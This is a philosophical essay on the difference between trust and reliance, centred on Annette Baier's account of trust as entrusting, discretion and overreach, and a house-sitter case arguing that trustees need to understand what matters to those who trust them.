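# Trust as Entrusting: What Trustworthiness Requires of People and Machines

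## What separates trust from reliance

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. It is part of friendship, medicine, trade and government, yet for a long time moral philosophers wrote little about it directly. Much of the present discussion goes back to Annette Baier, who complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) of "a strange silence" on the topic in the tradition she knew. She thought Plato and Aristotle had mostly taken trust for granted, and that later philosophers who discussed it had written about trust in God, in governments and in contracts. Her own examples were more ordinary, such as asking strangers for directions in a foreign city, falling asleep on a train beside passengers one has never met, and buying food without suspecting that anyone has poisoned it. In each case there is a truster, who trusts, and a trustee, who is trusted, sometimes without knowing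 it.

Suppose someone poisons the food on the shelves of the local shop. The customers may keep going because they have nowhere else to buy food, and they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. On Baier's description, they still rely on the people around them but no longer trust them.

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever the cause of that behaviour. People rely on chairs to hold them and on the temperature not to drop by twenty degrees in an afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton for the point that someone who relies on an event only needs to plan on its happening, and can do so despite having doubts. People can also rely on one another without trust, as a comedian relies on the audience's reactions and a blackmailer relies on the victim's fear.

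Baier's best-known illustration concerns Immanuel Kant, whose daily walks were so regular that his neighbours set their clocks by them. If Kant had overslept one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. The example is useful because Kant was a person, and a very dependable one. The neighbours could have been as confident in him as anyone is in a friend, and more confidence would still not have turned their reliance into trust.

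In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen retells the case in a way that shows a little more clearly what trust adds to reliance. A colleague passes your door every day at five minutes to noon, and you start to treat this as the signal to go and teach. If she fails to pass one day, you cannot reasonably criticize her. If she had promised to knock and then did not, you could, and you would feel betrayed, even though the outward event is nearly the same. The promise gives her an obligation, but it also gives you a reason to think that she has your interests in view, and philosophers disagree over which of these matters.

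Most of them agree that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts. The main exceptions are what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which you trust a person whenever you judge the risk of relying on that person to be low. By that standard the neighbours did trust Kant. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard 2026) describes a client who knows that his tax adviser is slapdash but expects a good tax return because the adviser's boss regularly audits the work. On a risk-assessment view this client also trusts his adviser, but Pritchard concludes that he relies on the adviser without trusting him. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "trust". Paul Faulkner, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, distinguishes a "predictive"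 sense of trust, which is reliance together with a belief that things will turn out well, from an "affective" sense, in which the truster also holds that the trustee ought to prove dependable. Anyone can reserve the word for the first attitude, but the second would then need another name, and it is the one that Baier and most of her successors have been trying to explain.

### How far betrayal is a test

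Philosophers after Baier have often treated betrayal as the sign that trust was present. Baier herself was more careful, writing that those who trust can be betrayed, "or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A friend who forgets to collect your parcel has let you down but has not betrayed you. *Disappointment* here means only that an expectation failed. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), a dialogue between social science and robotics, goes further than Baier and makes an intention to harm part of betrayal. Baier's first formula for trust covers a lack of good will as well as ill will, so indifference is enough to wrong someone who trusts.

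Even the careful version of the test fails in some cases. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping that being trusted will eventually make him more responsible. This is called therapeutic trust, and if the car comes back dented, the parents probably feel more disappointed than betrayed. Betrayal can also occur without trust. Hawley gives the example of Judas, who betrayed Jesus even though Jesus knew he would and so can hardly have trusted him not to. Jones raises a further objection, that a trustee may fail by accident, and then it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed.

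These cases count against defining trust as a readiness to feel betrayed. They weaken much less the contrast Baier drew using the example of Kant's neighbours, which requires only that some expectations, when they fail, give the truster a possible complaint against somebody, while others do not.

Just as trust is more than reliance, distrust is more than the absence of reliance. If you decide not to ask a colleague for help because you know she is terribly busy, she has no cause to mind. But if she found out that you distrusted her for no good reason, she would probably be hurt or angry. It is also possible to neither trust nor distrust someone.

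The formula "reliance plus" itself raises a harder puzzle. Marušić (2017), in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, points out that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A walker with one rickety bridge between her and home can decide to rely on it because a night on the hillside would be worse. Nobody can come to trust a person for that kind of reason. Baier made a similar point when she wrote that "Trust me!" is an invitation most of us cannot accept at will, because either we already trust the speaker or we want to know why we should. If trust were simply reliance with something added, it would be odd that we have so much less control over whether we trust than over whether we rely. Most philosophers keep the formula anyway, and it does no harm as long as one remembers that people cannot choose to trust just because trusting would be useful.

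### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude held by the truster, while trustworthiness is the property of the trustee that makes that trust well placed. People conflate the two in everyday talk because they hope to trust only the trustworthy, but each can occur without the other.

In the first case, which comes from Baier, patients and householders must leave it to surgeons and plumbers to decide exactly what needs doing. A surgeon who has been negligent, or worse, can therefore pass off the result as the unlucky outcome of an honest judgement. If the patient believes this, the surgeon keeps the patient's trust without being trustworthy, and so has the chance to do further harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the patient's trust may be *justified*, because the available evidence supported it, but it is not *well-grounded*, because the surgeon was not trustworthy.

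For the reverse case, take an infant that Baier imagines in passing, who refuses the mother's breast as if fearing poison. Suppose that the milk is wholesome and the mother devoted. She is exactly as trustworthy as she would have been if the child had fed. (Baier remarks that such newborns must be rare in any species that survives.)

Behaviour is distinct from both trust and trustworthiness. The customers of the shop with the poisoned food behave much as they did before, so an observer could not tell from counting their visits whether they still trusted anyone. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how people come to trust machines, also distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. A survey of patients' confidence in their surgeon therefore measures the patients' trust rather than the surgeon's trustworthiness, and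 the number of people who book an operation may reflect only the lack of another surgeon in town.

### Trusting someone, to do something, with something

The verb "trust" takes several grammatical forms, and philosophers have argued about which is most basic. The simplest is two-place trust, which relates only two terms: A trusts B. The other two forms are three-place. In the first of these, A trusts B to do X. You might trust your neighbour to water your plants while you are away, for example, but not to look after your daughter. In the second, A trusts B with C, where C is something that A values. Trusting the neighbour *to water* the plants specifies the act in advance, whereas trusting him *with* the plants specifies only what is in his care, so his job may include moving them out of a scorching window. Baier modelled her account of trust as entrusting on this last form.

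Most philosophers treat three-place trust as basic and define two-place trust in terms of it. Hawley, for example, holds that simply trusting someone is relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without having a task or a list of valued things in mind. Baier had already said that an account of trust must not require concepts that a small child cannot have. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton argue against the standard view by comparing trust with love. Hardly anyone thinks that Antony's love for Cleopatra needs analysing as love of her *for* something, and the same may be true of trust.

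Lars Hertzberg goes further, in a passage quoted in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*. He holds that reliance rests on beliefs about a person, whereas in trust the attitude comes first and may bring beliefs with it: "When I trust someone, it is *him* I trust". He concludes that if I trust someone, I cannot distrust him in any particular respect. This has some appeal as a description of an old friendship, but it fits badly with the neighbour, whom you can surely trust with the plants while doubting him as a childminder.

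Infant trust is a harder problem for the majority than the comparison with love. Defenders of the three-place view can answer that comparison by saying that trust is different, or by producing a reduction that works, as Hawley tries to do. It is less clear what they could say about an infant, who trusts without any idea of commitments. Baier also expected her own form to involve "some distortion and regimentation of some cases", but judged that it would help more than it hindered. Its advantage for anyone who wants to know what a trustee must be like is that they have to say what the trustee has been given to look after.

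### Trust in people and trust in things

People say they trust their car to start on a frosty morning, or that a skydiver trusts her parachute. Pritchard calls this object trust and contrasts it with interpersonal trust, the kind a wife has in her husband's fidelity or a tourist in the person at the information booth. Both involve reliance, and object trust seems to consist of little else. But a person who lets you down may have betrayed you, whereas a car that doesn't start has only failed to do what you expected.

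The labels distinguish kinds of trust, not necessarily kinds of things trusted. Kant's neighbours had the same attitude towards him as people have towards a clock. Conversely, someone might trust a thermometer as one trusts a friend, though Pritchard comments that such a person would be mistaken about thermometers.

Nguyen thinks this picture underestimates our trust in objects. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and they feel something much sharper than disappointment when it fails them. Earthquake survivors report that they no longer trust the ground. Nguyen explains these reactions by describing a form of trust that consists in *not questioning*. When you cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, you rely on the ground at every step because there is nothing else to stand on, but you test it first and worry about it throughout. On an ordinary pavement, you don't think about whether the ground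 will hold. If it gives way, you are shocked in roughly the way you would be if your memory or hands failed you, because you had been treating the ground as part of your own functioning. Nguyen does not suggest that the ground is to blame, but he proposes that trust in agents and trust in objects are two forms of the same thing, and that both go beyond mere reliance.

Much of Nguyen's evidence is about how people speak, and he admits that philosophers who work on trust tend to find this way of speaking bizarre. He does seem to have identified a real difference between anxious and untroubled reliance, but it is not the difference Baier identified. Kant's neighbours may well have set their clocks by his walks without any doubt, in which case they trusted him in Nguyen's sense, but he still owed them nothing. People can take an unquestioning attitude towards almost anything, so that attitude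 cannot be what separates a broken promise from a missed walk.

Two questions remain. The first is what interpersonal trust adds to reliance, and so what a trustee must have or do to deserve it. Baier's answer was goodwill, which many of her successors have rejected. The second is whether a machine could meet that requirement, whatever it is. Jones once wrote that machinery "can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By "artificial" agents she meant firms and government bodies, but her wording leaves open whether a machine that acts for people would count as an agent. Pritchard separates the question of whether a given machine meets the conditions for interpersonal trust from the question of whether those conditions even apply to it, as they do to a liar but not to a thermometer.

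## Annette Baier's account of trust as entrusting

Nobody can look after everything they value without help. Baier opens *Trust and Antitrust* with small examples of this. She cannot guard her stamp collection at all hours or take her rubber tree with her when she travels, so she has to leave them with someone. Only a Stoic avoids the problem, by caring about nothing that other people could damage, and Baier thinks that would leave little to care about besides the stars and one's own virtue.

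A stamp collection mostly needs guarding, but the things people value most need more than that. Health and children need tending, a reputation depends on what others say, and conversation, chamber music, trade and political life exist only when several people take part. Baier observes that anyone in a position to tend such a thing can also damage it, so people who want help have to accept the risk of harm. A nurse who gives a patient medicine, for example, could give the wrong dose.

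Dependence makes people vulnerable, but vulnerable people do not always trust. The customers who kept buying food after the poisonings were as vulnerable as before. Baier therefore first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to another's lack of good will. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that by "accepted" she meant more than a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage. Acceptance also includes something close to welcoming one's situation, rather than feeling anxious about it or resenting it, and the customers had lost this kind of acceptance.

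Baier defines trust by its risks because she thinks people usually notice they trusted someone only after that person has hurt them, and often trust without any particular benefit in mind, even when they do benefit.

### The schema and the place of discretion

To call someone vulnerable tells us little until we know what others could harm. Baier therefore proposes to distinguish forms of trust by the goods that people leave within one another's reach. She credits the approach to John Locke, who wrote about trust in governments and officials, and it leads her to model trusting on entrusting, or handing something over to another person's care. Her schema is:

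*A trusts B with C when A leaves B some of the care of C, which A values, and B has some discretion in caring for it.*

Later in the paper she describes trust as "reliance on others' competence and willingness to look after, rather than harm," what one has left with them. A trustee can thus fail by being bad at the job or not wanting to do it. Naming C shows another kind of failure, which concerns the scope of the job.

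In a footnote, Baier defends the condition about discretion against the objection that it is too strong. A reader for *Ethics*, which published the paper, had suggested that a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter at the corner mailbox gives him no discretion. Baier replied that "life is full of surprises" and gave the example of Inauguration Day in Washington, when the authorities sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution. A child who finds the box sealed should bring the letter home, not leave it on the ledge or wander too far in search of another box. The parent trusts him to see this even though neither of them thought of it beforehand.

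The parent could add "and if the box is sealed, come home", but no list of instructions covers everything. Baier makes a similar point about plumbers. A householder would have to be a competent plumber herself to list the acceptable ways of clearing a drain, and she would not think to forbid explosives.

The letter case establishes only a fairly modest point. On most days the box is open and the child uses no judgement, so Baier has to say that the parent trusts him with discretion he will probably never use. I think this is plausible, because a parent who expected him to abandon the letter at the first difficulty would not send him.

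### Overreach, and strangers who should leave us alone

In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, and he may be right about the colour. But he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the decoration. This is overreach, which means taking charge of more than the truster left with you. It shows that goodwill is not enough to make someone trustworthy.

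A friend can overreach too. When you confide your troubles to her, you trust her to listen and to keep them private. Baier calls it "interfering impertinence" if she then sets about removing the cause of your troubles without consulting you, because you told her about your affairs but didn't ask her to manage them. She still has to judge how to respond and, unless you swore her to absolute secrecy, when she may tell someone else. In *Baier's Hume*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper adds the case of a secretary whose job is to retype a manuscript but who also edits the prose.

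Baier says only that normal people can pick up the cues about where the limits of a trust are. This is a little thin, since the parents presumably never told the babysitter not to paint. Nor could they have protected themselves by listing everything he must leave alone, because if a pipe burst above the cot, they would want him to move the furniture and perhaps even to break down the bathroom door. Baier's account therefore depends heavily on his being able to work out from the situation what they have left to him.

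The schema seems to fit badly where people mainly want others to leave them alone. Baier imagines going into some lonely library stacks after glancing at the few people there and judging them harmless. The valued thing is her bodily safety, and perhaps her purse. It is natural to say that she trusts these strangers not to interfere with her. But suppose some books are about to topple onto her head and one of the strangers shoves her out of the way, hard enough to hurt. She would be grateful, although a shove is interference. If a stranger instead seized her from behind, frightened her without harming her, and sincerely explained that it was for her own good, to teach her to be more careful, she would demand to know what business that was of the stranger's.

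Both strangers laid hands on her with her safety in mind. Baier explains the difference by saying that she had trusted them with her peace and safety there and then, not with her long-term safety. The results don't explain it, because although the shove prevented an injury, the fright might prevent a worse one next year and would still be an outrage. This seems to me the best evidence Baier gives for including C in the schema.

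To cover trust in strangers, Baier has to use "care" in a very weak sense. On her account, a stranger who sits reading in the next aisle is looking after her safety. She accepts this, and says that when we trust strangers to leave us alone, we trust them with the "care" of our autonomy. If one formula has to cover both strangers and parents, this is better than treating all trust as trust in others not to interfere. A parent who leaves a child with a separated spouse wants the spouse to do much more than not interfere with the child's development. It is still odd, though, to say that Baier has entrusted something to people who may not have noticed her.

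### Why abuse is hard to detect

We trust a mailman to deliver our letters without tampering with them, and to some extent we let him judge what counts as tampering. Normally he is supposed to deliver even a postcard unread. Baier remembers mailmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who read her postcards and told her the news as they handed them over, for instance that her relatives had recovered and would soon arrive. A less friendly man could have used what he read for blackmail. But because these mailmen took an interest in her plans, they knew when and where she had moved, and they brought her mail to the new address without instructions.

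The mailman's case complicates the babysitter's. Baier says that reading someone's postcards may on occasion be proper, or at least not wrong, even though it looks like clear overreach. The cases probably differ because the mailman's curiosity helped him deliver the mail, whereas the babysitter's purple paint did nothing for the child. Reading the postcards also gave him the means to blackmail Baier. A strict rule against it would have protected her from that, but she would not have received the letters.

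You can check a result against an exact instruction, but when you give someone discretion, you have to ask whether a competent and well-meaning person might have decided as he did. Often you left the matter to him because you could not judge it yourself. A bad outcome proves little, because honest judgements also turn out badly, and the negligent surgeon took advantage of this. Baier concludes that the special vulnerability in trust is to harm we have not yet noticed and to disguised ill will. When we trust people to use their discretion well, we also trust them not to mislead us about how they have used it. Beyond a certain point, monitoring them more closely means trusting them less, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

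Since honest mistakes happen, trusters also need discretion in judging what counts as a failure and whether to mention it. Baier thinks a trusting relationship breaks down quickly when one party forgives nothing and the other cannot bear criticism. It has a better chance if the truster can overlook some bad outcomes and the trustee can accept forgiveness and forgive unfair criticism. Baier admits that a lapse the truster tactfully overlooks may have been a deliberate abuse.

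She came back to forgiveness in her Tanner Lectures at Princeton in March 1991. In a story by John Updike, a father coaxes his three-year-old son Harold to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, then fails to catch him. The father pulls Harold out, spluttering, and the mother slaps the father's face. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. Baier does not find this strange, because the father had been affectionate and had merely misjudged what the two of them could do, and incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. His mother's anger is what frightened Harold, even though it was on his behalf.

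People can also forgive too much. Baier imagines that her mailman stops bringing letters up the long drive she shares with two neighbours because one neighbour's dog has bitten him. She would forgive him. But suppose everyone else who makes deliveries, bitten or not, then starts leaving her things at the end of the drive while still going to the neighbours' doors. They probably do this because she never complains, and the neighbours are likely to get worse service soon too. Baier says trust "comes in webs, not in single strands", so a truster who puts up with everything can also harm other people. She looked for a rule about how often to forgive and did not find one.

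### Trust that nobody decided to give

Entrusting something normally means handing it over on purpose, often with some formality. Most trust instead grows gradually, and people often cannot say when it started. Baier raised this difficulty herself, and replied that she was borrowing only two features of entrusting: what one leaves with another person can be specific and limited, and the other person has discretion in looking after it. By 1997 she was calling the entrusting model her "much criticized second approximation" and protesting that she had gone out of her way to cancel any suggestion of choice or explicitness.

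For adults this reply seems good enough. You may never have decided to trust a colleague with your reputation, but if she started spreading rumours about you, you would discover that you had been trusting her, and you could say what you had entrusted to her. Baier's reply also fits her refusal to treat promises as the model for trust. Unlike most trust, trust in a promise can begin at will, has a stated purpose and carries limited risk.

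Infants are a harder case because they cannot tell us afterwards what they had entrusted to anyone. Baier makes their trust the starting point for everyone else's. Trust is much easier to maintain than to start, so unless some of it were innate, it would seem "a miracle that trust ever occurs". She supposes that infants are born with some confidence in those who support them, which lasts until something destroys it. They show it by accepting food and letting adults come close. We then have to explain why people stop trusting or transfer their trust, rather than how they began to trust.

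We also cannot treat infant trust as an implicit bargain, because the child has no concept of a bargain and the parent's duties do not depend on any later return. A parent who knew that he or the child would die within ten years would have the same responsibilities in the meantime.

That rules out contracts, but Baier's own schema may not do better. Faulkner objected that an infant has no list of valued things in mind either. Baier could answer that the infant need not know what C is, because an onlooker can see that the infant's food and shelter are in the parents' care and that the parents have enormous discretion over both. This seems right as far as it goes. But Baier defined C as something the truster cares about, and her list of what trustworthy parents look after includes education and privacy, which a newborn doesn't care about, so the schema fits infants only for the few things they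 already want.

Baier's own view of infant trust was not entirely settled. In the 1997 reply she asked whether accepting another's power might be too complex an attitude to attribute to a newborn. In the Tanner Lectures she changed her mind about what infant trust looks like, agreeing with psychologists such as Erik Erikson that a child shows trust by being willing to let the parent out of sight. This requires more of the child than feeding does, since the child must in some sense expect the parent to come back.

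Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, thinks that Baier makes a more serious mistake about children. Baier asks why a child who has begun to reflect should have confidence in her parents, and answers that what is good for the child is usually good for the parents too, especially if they love her. Hertzberg says that children go on trusting their parents because those people are their parents. A child who needed Baier's reasons would already have lost her trust, and would be working out whether to count on her parents in future. He adds that children learn from the adults around them what it is to have a reason for anything, so they cannot begin by assessing those adults.

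Some of Hertzberg's criticism is unfair. Baier offered reasons only for the child who has become self-conscious about trusting, and she held that infant trust normally does not need to be won. Hertzberg also claims that, on her view, parents would have no obligation to honour a child's trust if the child lacked such reasons, which is hard to reconcile with what she says about parents' duties.

Hertzberg's objection that Baier describes trust from the truster's side is stronger. His example is Pedro, a street boy in Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados*. The principal of a reform school sends Pedro on an errand with fifty pesos, and a member of his old gang robs him on the way. Pedro resists, and afterwards is too ashamed to go back. Hertzberg thinks Pedro might well have pocketed the money if the principal had simply dropped it. Baier's schema fits the errand, with the money as C, but it does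 not explain why the principal's trust mattered so much to Pedro. The schema cannot include whatever Pedro felt, because it also has to cover the strangers in the library, who do not know that anyone trusts them.

### People we would trust with nothing

There are some people you would not trust with anything. Your distrust of such a person explains why you would not trust him with your keys or your secrets; you have not decided about each of them separately. If so, plain trust comes before trust with particular things, and Baier's schema seems to have the order backwards. She raised this objection herself near the end of the paper and conceded that it held some truth her account had not captured. In an earlier draft, she had described plain trust as a ghost that haunted her account of "fancy" trust.

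Her explanation of the ghost is largely political. You may have enemies, perhaps class enemies, whom you would not trust even to spare your life if you raised a white flag, so fighting to the death would seem safer. In a systematically unjust society, some people's interests are so opposed that the weaker would be unwise to entrust anything to the stronger. But she thinks such total opposition is rare, and that her account has the merit of showing how we can still trust people in some respects when our interests partly conflict with theirs.

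The merit is real, since two people after a bitter divorce may trust each other with the children and with nothing else, and a theory with only plain trust would have trouble describing them. But I don't think the rest of the reply meets the objection, which was about which kind of trust comes first. How often people distrust each other completely is irrelevant to that. Her explanation also covers only those whose position in a bad system makes them enemies. People refuse to trust a particular swindler with anything, too, and they trust an old friend without having any particular good in mind.

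It is reasonable to say that plain trust in an old friend builds up from particular cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to forming a long-term view of someone from a series of separate dealings. This does not explain why you would refuse to trust an enemy from the start, when there have been no dealings to build on. Baier did not claim to have got rid of the ghost of plain trust, and wrote that it "ought to continue to haunt" her account. Her schema may be better at describing how people divide up their trust than at explaining why they trust one person and not another.

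### What the Tanner Lectures changed

In 1986 Baier defined trust as *letting* other people take care of something. In 1991 she kept the idea of handing over discretion but described the attitude behind it more fully, as a combination of a belief, a feeling and an intention. The belief, usually unspoken, is that the others are competent and have goodwill. The feeling is easiest to notice when it is lost, such as after moving from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. The intention is a willingness to remain in the others' power and to leave them some discretion.

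Trustworthiness has the same three parts. The trustworthy person feels some concern for the truster, believes she is responsible for what the truster has left with her, and intends to meet that responsibility competently and with good grace. This partly answers Hertzberg, who concentrates on the earlier paper. It gives Pedro a responsibility he can recognise and feel, but it still does not explain how the principal's trust created that responsibility.

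Baier also noticed that she had been thinking mainly about people who come close enough to hurt us, with whom we take the risk of lowering our guard. We take a different risk when we let people go where we cannot see them, because we give up knowing what they are doing. As a rough guide, she says, we trust strangers close up and intimates at a distance. There are plenty of exceptions: we let a surgeon we don't know take someone we love off to the operating theatre, and we may not trust a clumsy husband to remove a splinter from under a fingernail. She tried to reduce the two risks to one by suggesting that people who come close also get to know us in ways that expose us, but she gave this up because a torturer does not need to know anything special about his victim.

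Her most important addition concerns people who have discretion and do not use it. The 1986 paper already gave the example of a friend who leaves her suddenly ill mother to fend for herself because she promised to help Baier move house. Baier would accept no more promises from this friend. In the lectures, she generalizes this. To trust, she says, is "to delay the accounting for a while" and wait to see how the other person has looked after your welfare. A man who gives his bank a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday is completely dependable, but you could only say ironically or sourly that you trust him to remember the date.

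She takes the same view of university administrators who respond to every budget crisis by cutting all departments equally, whatever their needs. Their decisions are easy to predict and nobody can accuse them of favouritism, but they have avoided their job, which was to think about what the university is for.

It might seem perverse to count predictability against a trustee, since nobody wants an unpredictable mailman. A child who posted letters without thinking would do perfectly well almost every day of the year, and his lack of judgment would show only when he came to a sealed box.

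## Why a trustee may need to understand what matters

The child who finds the mailbox sealed will bring the letter home only if he knows that it is important. He does not obviously need to know what it says or why his parent wants it to arrive. Baier asks about as much of trustees in general. She writes that people who trust us rely on us "to realize what it is" that they have put in our care. The babysitter with the purple paint failed at this because he thought the nursery was in his charge as well as the child. But you can know exactly what a friend has left with you without knowing why it matters to her. The claim that a trustworthy person must also understand why it matters goes further than Baier does and needs an argument.

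Realising what is at stake also differs from realising that someone trusts you. A stranger in the library can see that falling books threaten another reader without thinking about trust. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists as disputed whether a trustee's motivation must come from realising that someone is trusting her.

Baier comes closest to the stronger demand when she discusses her mailmen. She trusts them "to take enough interest in us and in the nature of our mail" to decide sensibly what to do with it. A mailman who takes that much interest will often find out why a parcel matters, but Baier does not say he has to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones suggests that the competence we expect of a trustee may include moral skills, such as knowing what it means to be honest or caring. Other philosophers, including Carolyn McLeod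 and Bernd Lahno, think that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. Yet a person could know what honesty is, and share most of your values, without knowing why you keep a particular box of papers. The argument below draws mainly on Baier, but she does not reach its conclusion.

### A house-sitter and a burst pipe

Ruth goes walking in the mountains for ten days, where she can't be reached by phone, and Sam looks after her house. Before she leaves, she shows him a cardboard box of letters in the study and asks him to take care of it. On the fourth day a pipe bursts above the study, and by the time Sam gets home, the letters are soaked in their envelopes. If he opens the envelopes now and lays the sheets out to dry, he can probably save most of the writing. But he will see some of what the letters say, and so will the neighbours who have come to help mop up.

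What Sam should do depends on why Ruth keeps the letters. If her late husband wrote them and she likes to reread them, Sam should open every envelope and dry the sheets as gently as he can, because she wants the actual paper her husband wrote on. If the letters are evidence in a dispute with a former business partner, photographing each page before the ink runs and noting which envelope it came from is more urgent. If a friend wrote them in confidence, and Ruth has promised that nobody will read them before the friend collects them, Sam should probably leave the envelopes shut, even if this ruins the letters. Ruth's instruction was the same in each case, so Sam can't work out from it alone whether opening the envelopes would be devoted care or a serious breach of trust.

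This suggests an argument:

1. To entrust something to a person is to leave that person some discretion.
2. No set of instructions covers every case that might come up.
3. In a case the instructions do not cover, the right thing to do depends on why the thing matters to the truster.
4. So a trustee who lacks the truster's reasons will get such cases right only by luck.
5. Someone who would get them right only by luck is not trustworthy with the thing.

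It follows that a trustworthy person must have the truster's reasons in a usable form. This conclusion depends on the step from luck to trustworthiness, which treats understanding as part of a trustee's competence. If Sam has to guess what taking care of the letters involves, he is not fully competent to do it, however willing he is.

### What counts as understanding why

Ruth might have told Sam, "They're from my husband." He would then know why the letters matter and could tell the neighbours, but it is less certain that he could use that knowledge. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing why something is so from understanding why. If plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing, a student knows why it is wrong once she knows that it is stealing and that this is the reason. To understand why, she must also be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her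 own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion. She must be able to do the same for similar cases, such as a comedian who performs another comedian's jokes.

Hills writes about moral claims, and the claim that a box of letters matters to Ruth is not a moral one, but her list applies to it fairly easily. If Sam understands why the letters matter, he can follow Ruth's sister when she explains that photographs would be no comfort. He can explain in his own words why the letters matter when the plumber suggests throwing them away. And when he finds an old shopping list in the husband's handwriting at the bottom of the wet box, he dries that too. Ruth never mentioned the list, and it isn't a letter, so a sitter who had only memorised her sentence might well have thrown it away.

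A trustee needs moral understanding mainly to handle new cases, and may not need the ability to explain at all. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defends the simpler view that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. It criticises Hills's conception as too narrow, partly for failing to account for the importance of first-personal experience. A neighbour who has lost her own husband might rescue the shopping list at once but be unable to tell the plumber why. It would be strange to call her less trustworthy with the letters than a more articulate person who did the same. Explanations are still useful because they help trusters judge a trustee. Ruth will want to know why Sam opened her envelopes, and his answer may be better evidence about him than the state of the paper.

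Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, finds a different gap in Hills's account. He argues that a person can explain a fact without seeing how it bears on what to do. His example is Nutro, a selfish nutritionist who knows in great detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill but does not treat her illness as a reason to look after her. Sam could likewise give a moving account of Ruth's marriage while standing in two inches of water next to the box, and still not know what to do. The argument from discretion requires him to see that, because Ruth wants the paper itself, photographs will not do and he should open the envelopes tonight. So "understanding why" has to mean grasping the reasons well enough to act on them in new cases.

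Even this doesn't guarantee the right decision. Dishaw describes a journalist, Anna, who is about to report from a dangerous area. She knows that telling her parents the truth would give them sleepless nights and that hiding it would mean lying. After careful thought she decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is a mistake. Her colleague Xavier understands why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety, but he gives his own parents' anxiety no weight when he decides what to tell them. Dishaw still credits Anna with a partial understanding of her situation that Xavier lacks. The difference matters for judging trustees. If Sam weighs Ruth's privacy against the survival of the letters and gets it wrong, she may wish he had decided otherwise, but she has little reason to think him untrustworthy. She would have more reason if he had never considered her privacy.

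### Understanding without agreeing, and caring without understanding

Sam may understand why Ruth keeps the letters but think she is wrong to do so. Perhaps he finds it morbid to reread a dead man's letters and believes she would be happier without them. He can still save the shopping list, because he knows what it would mean to her.

The argument from discretion does not require the trustee to agree with the truster. Sam only needs to understand why the letters matter *to Ruth*, and he can do that whether or not she is right to value them. He does not need to understand why they are worth keeping, and if he is right that they are not, he cannot, because a person can understand why something is so only if it is so. As Dishaw points out, nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it.

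Still, agreement would often help, which may explain some of the appeal of the view that trust involves shared values. When something unexpected happens, a sitter who treasures his own father's letters can consult his own feelings, whereas a sceptic has to work out what Ruth would feel and will probably make more mistakes. But shared values can also mislead a sitter. If Ruth had promised her friend to keep the letters unread, a sitter who loves old letters might be more likely than the sceptic to open them.

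Caring about the truster is also different from understanding what matters to her. Suppose Ruth's young nephew, who adores her, sees her crying over the wet letters and puts them in a hot oven to dry. FFI Practitioner's *Building a Culture of Care in Trusts*, an article about people who administer legal trusts, uses two terms that the philosopher Kurt Riezler drew from Homer: *phrontis*, the thoughtful side of care, and *epimeleia*, care as applied effort. The nephew has plenty of *epimeleia*. Someone else might understand the letters as well as Ruth does and still leave them in the water because he would rather watch football. Whether a trustworthy person has to care about the truster, or only has to do what she undertook to do, is a question about motives, and we cannot settle it by asking what she understands.

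### How far the argument holds

On Baier's account, the premise about discretion is true by definition. It limits the conclusion, because when a truster leaves a trustee little discretion, the argument can establish only that the trustee needs a little understanding of what matters.

The premise about instructions also looks secure, given Baier's examples of the mailbox and the plumber. A catch-all clause, such as "ring me if anything goes wrong" or "if in doubt, do nothing", doesn't always cover what a list leaves out. The child with the letter in effect follows such a rule, which works because his parent is at home and can decide what to do next. But Ruth is on a mountain, and if Sam did nothing the letters would stay in the water.

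Instructions can also fail in cases they do cover. Suppose Ruth had said, "Don't move the box." A sitter who left it in a flooded study would have done exactly what she asked. Baier says something similar about Shylock in *The Merchant of Venice*. He broke no agreement, but she thinks him untrustworthy because he insisted on the letter of it and ignored the unwritten conditions and exceptions that people generally understood. A trustee may need to know the point of an instruction to see when it no longer applies.

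It is less clear that the right action always depends on why the thing matters. If Sam had come home ten minutes after the pipe burst, when the box was still dry, he should have carried it upstairs whatever was in it. Someone looking after cash or spare keys nearly always needs to know only that the owner wants them kept safe. The premise holds only when different reasons for valuing a thing call for different actions. This is common with children. Parents who want a child to be happy and parents who want her to be a concert pianist will want different things from a babysitter who hears her crying over her scales. Looking after most of the goods that Baier thought we cannot look after alone, including health, reputation and political life, seems more like looking after a child than looking after cash.

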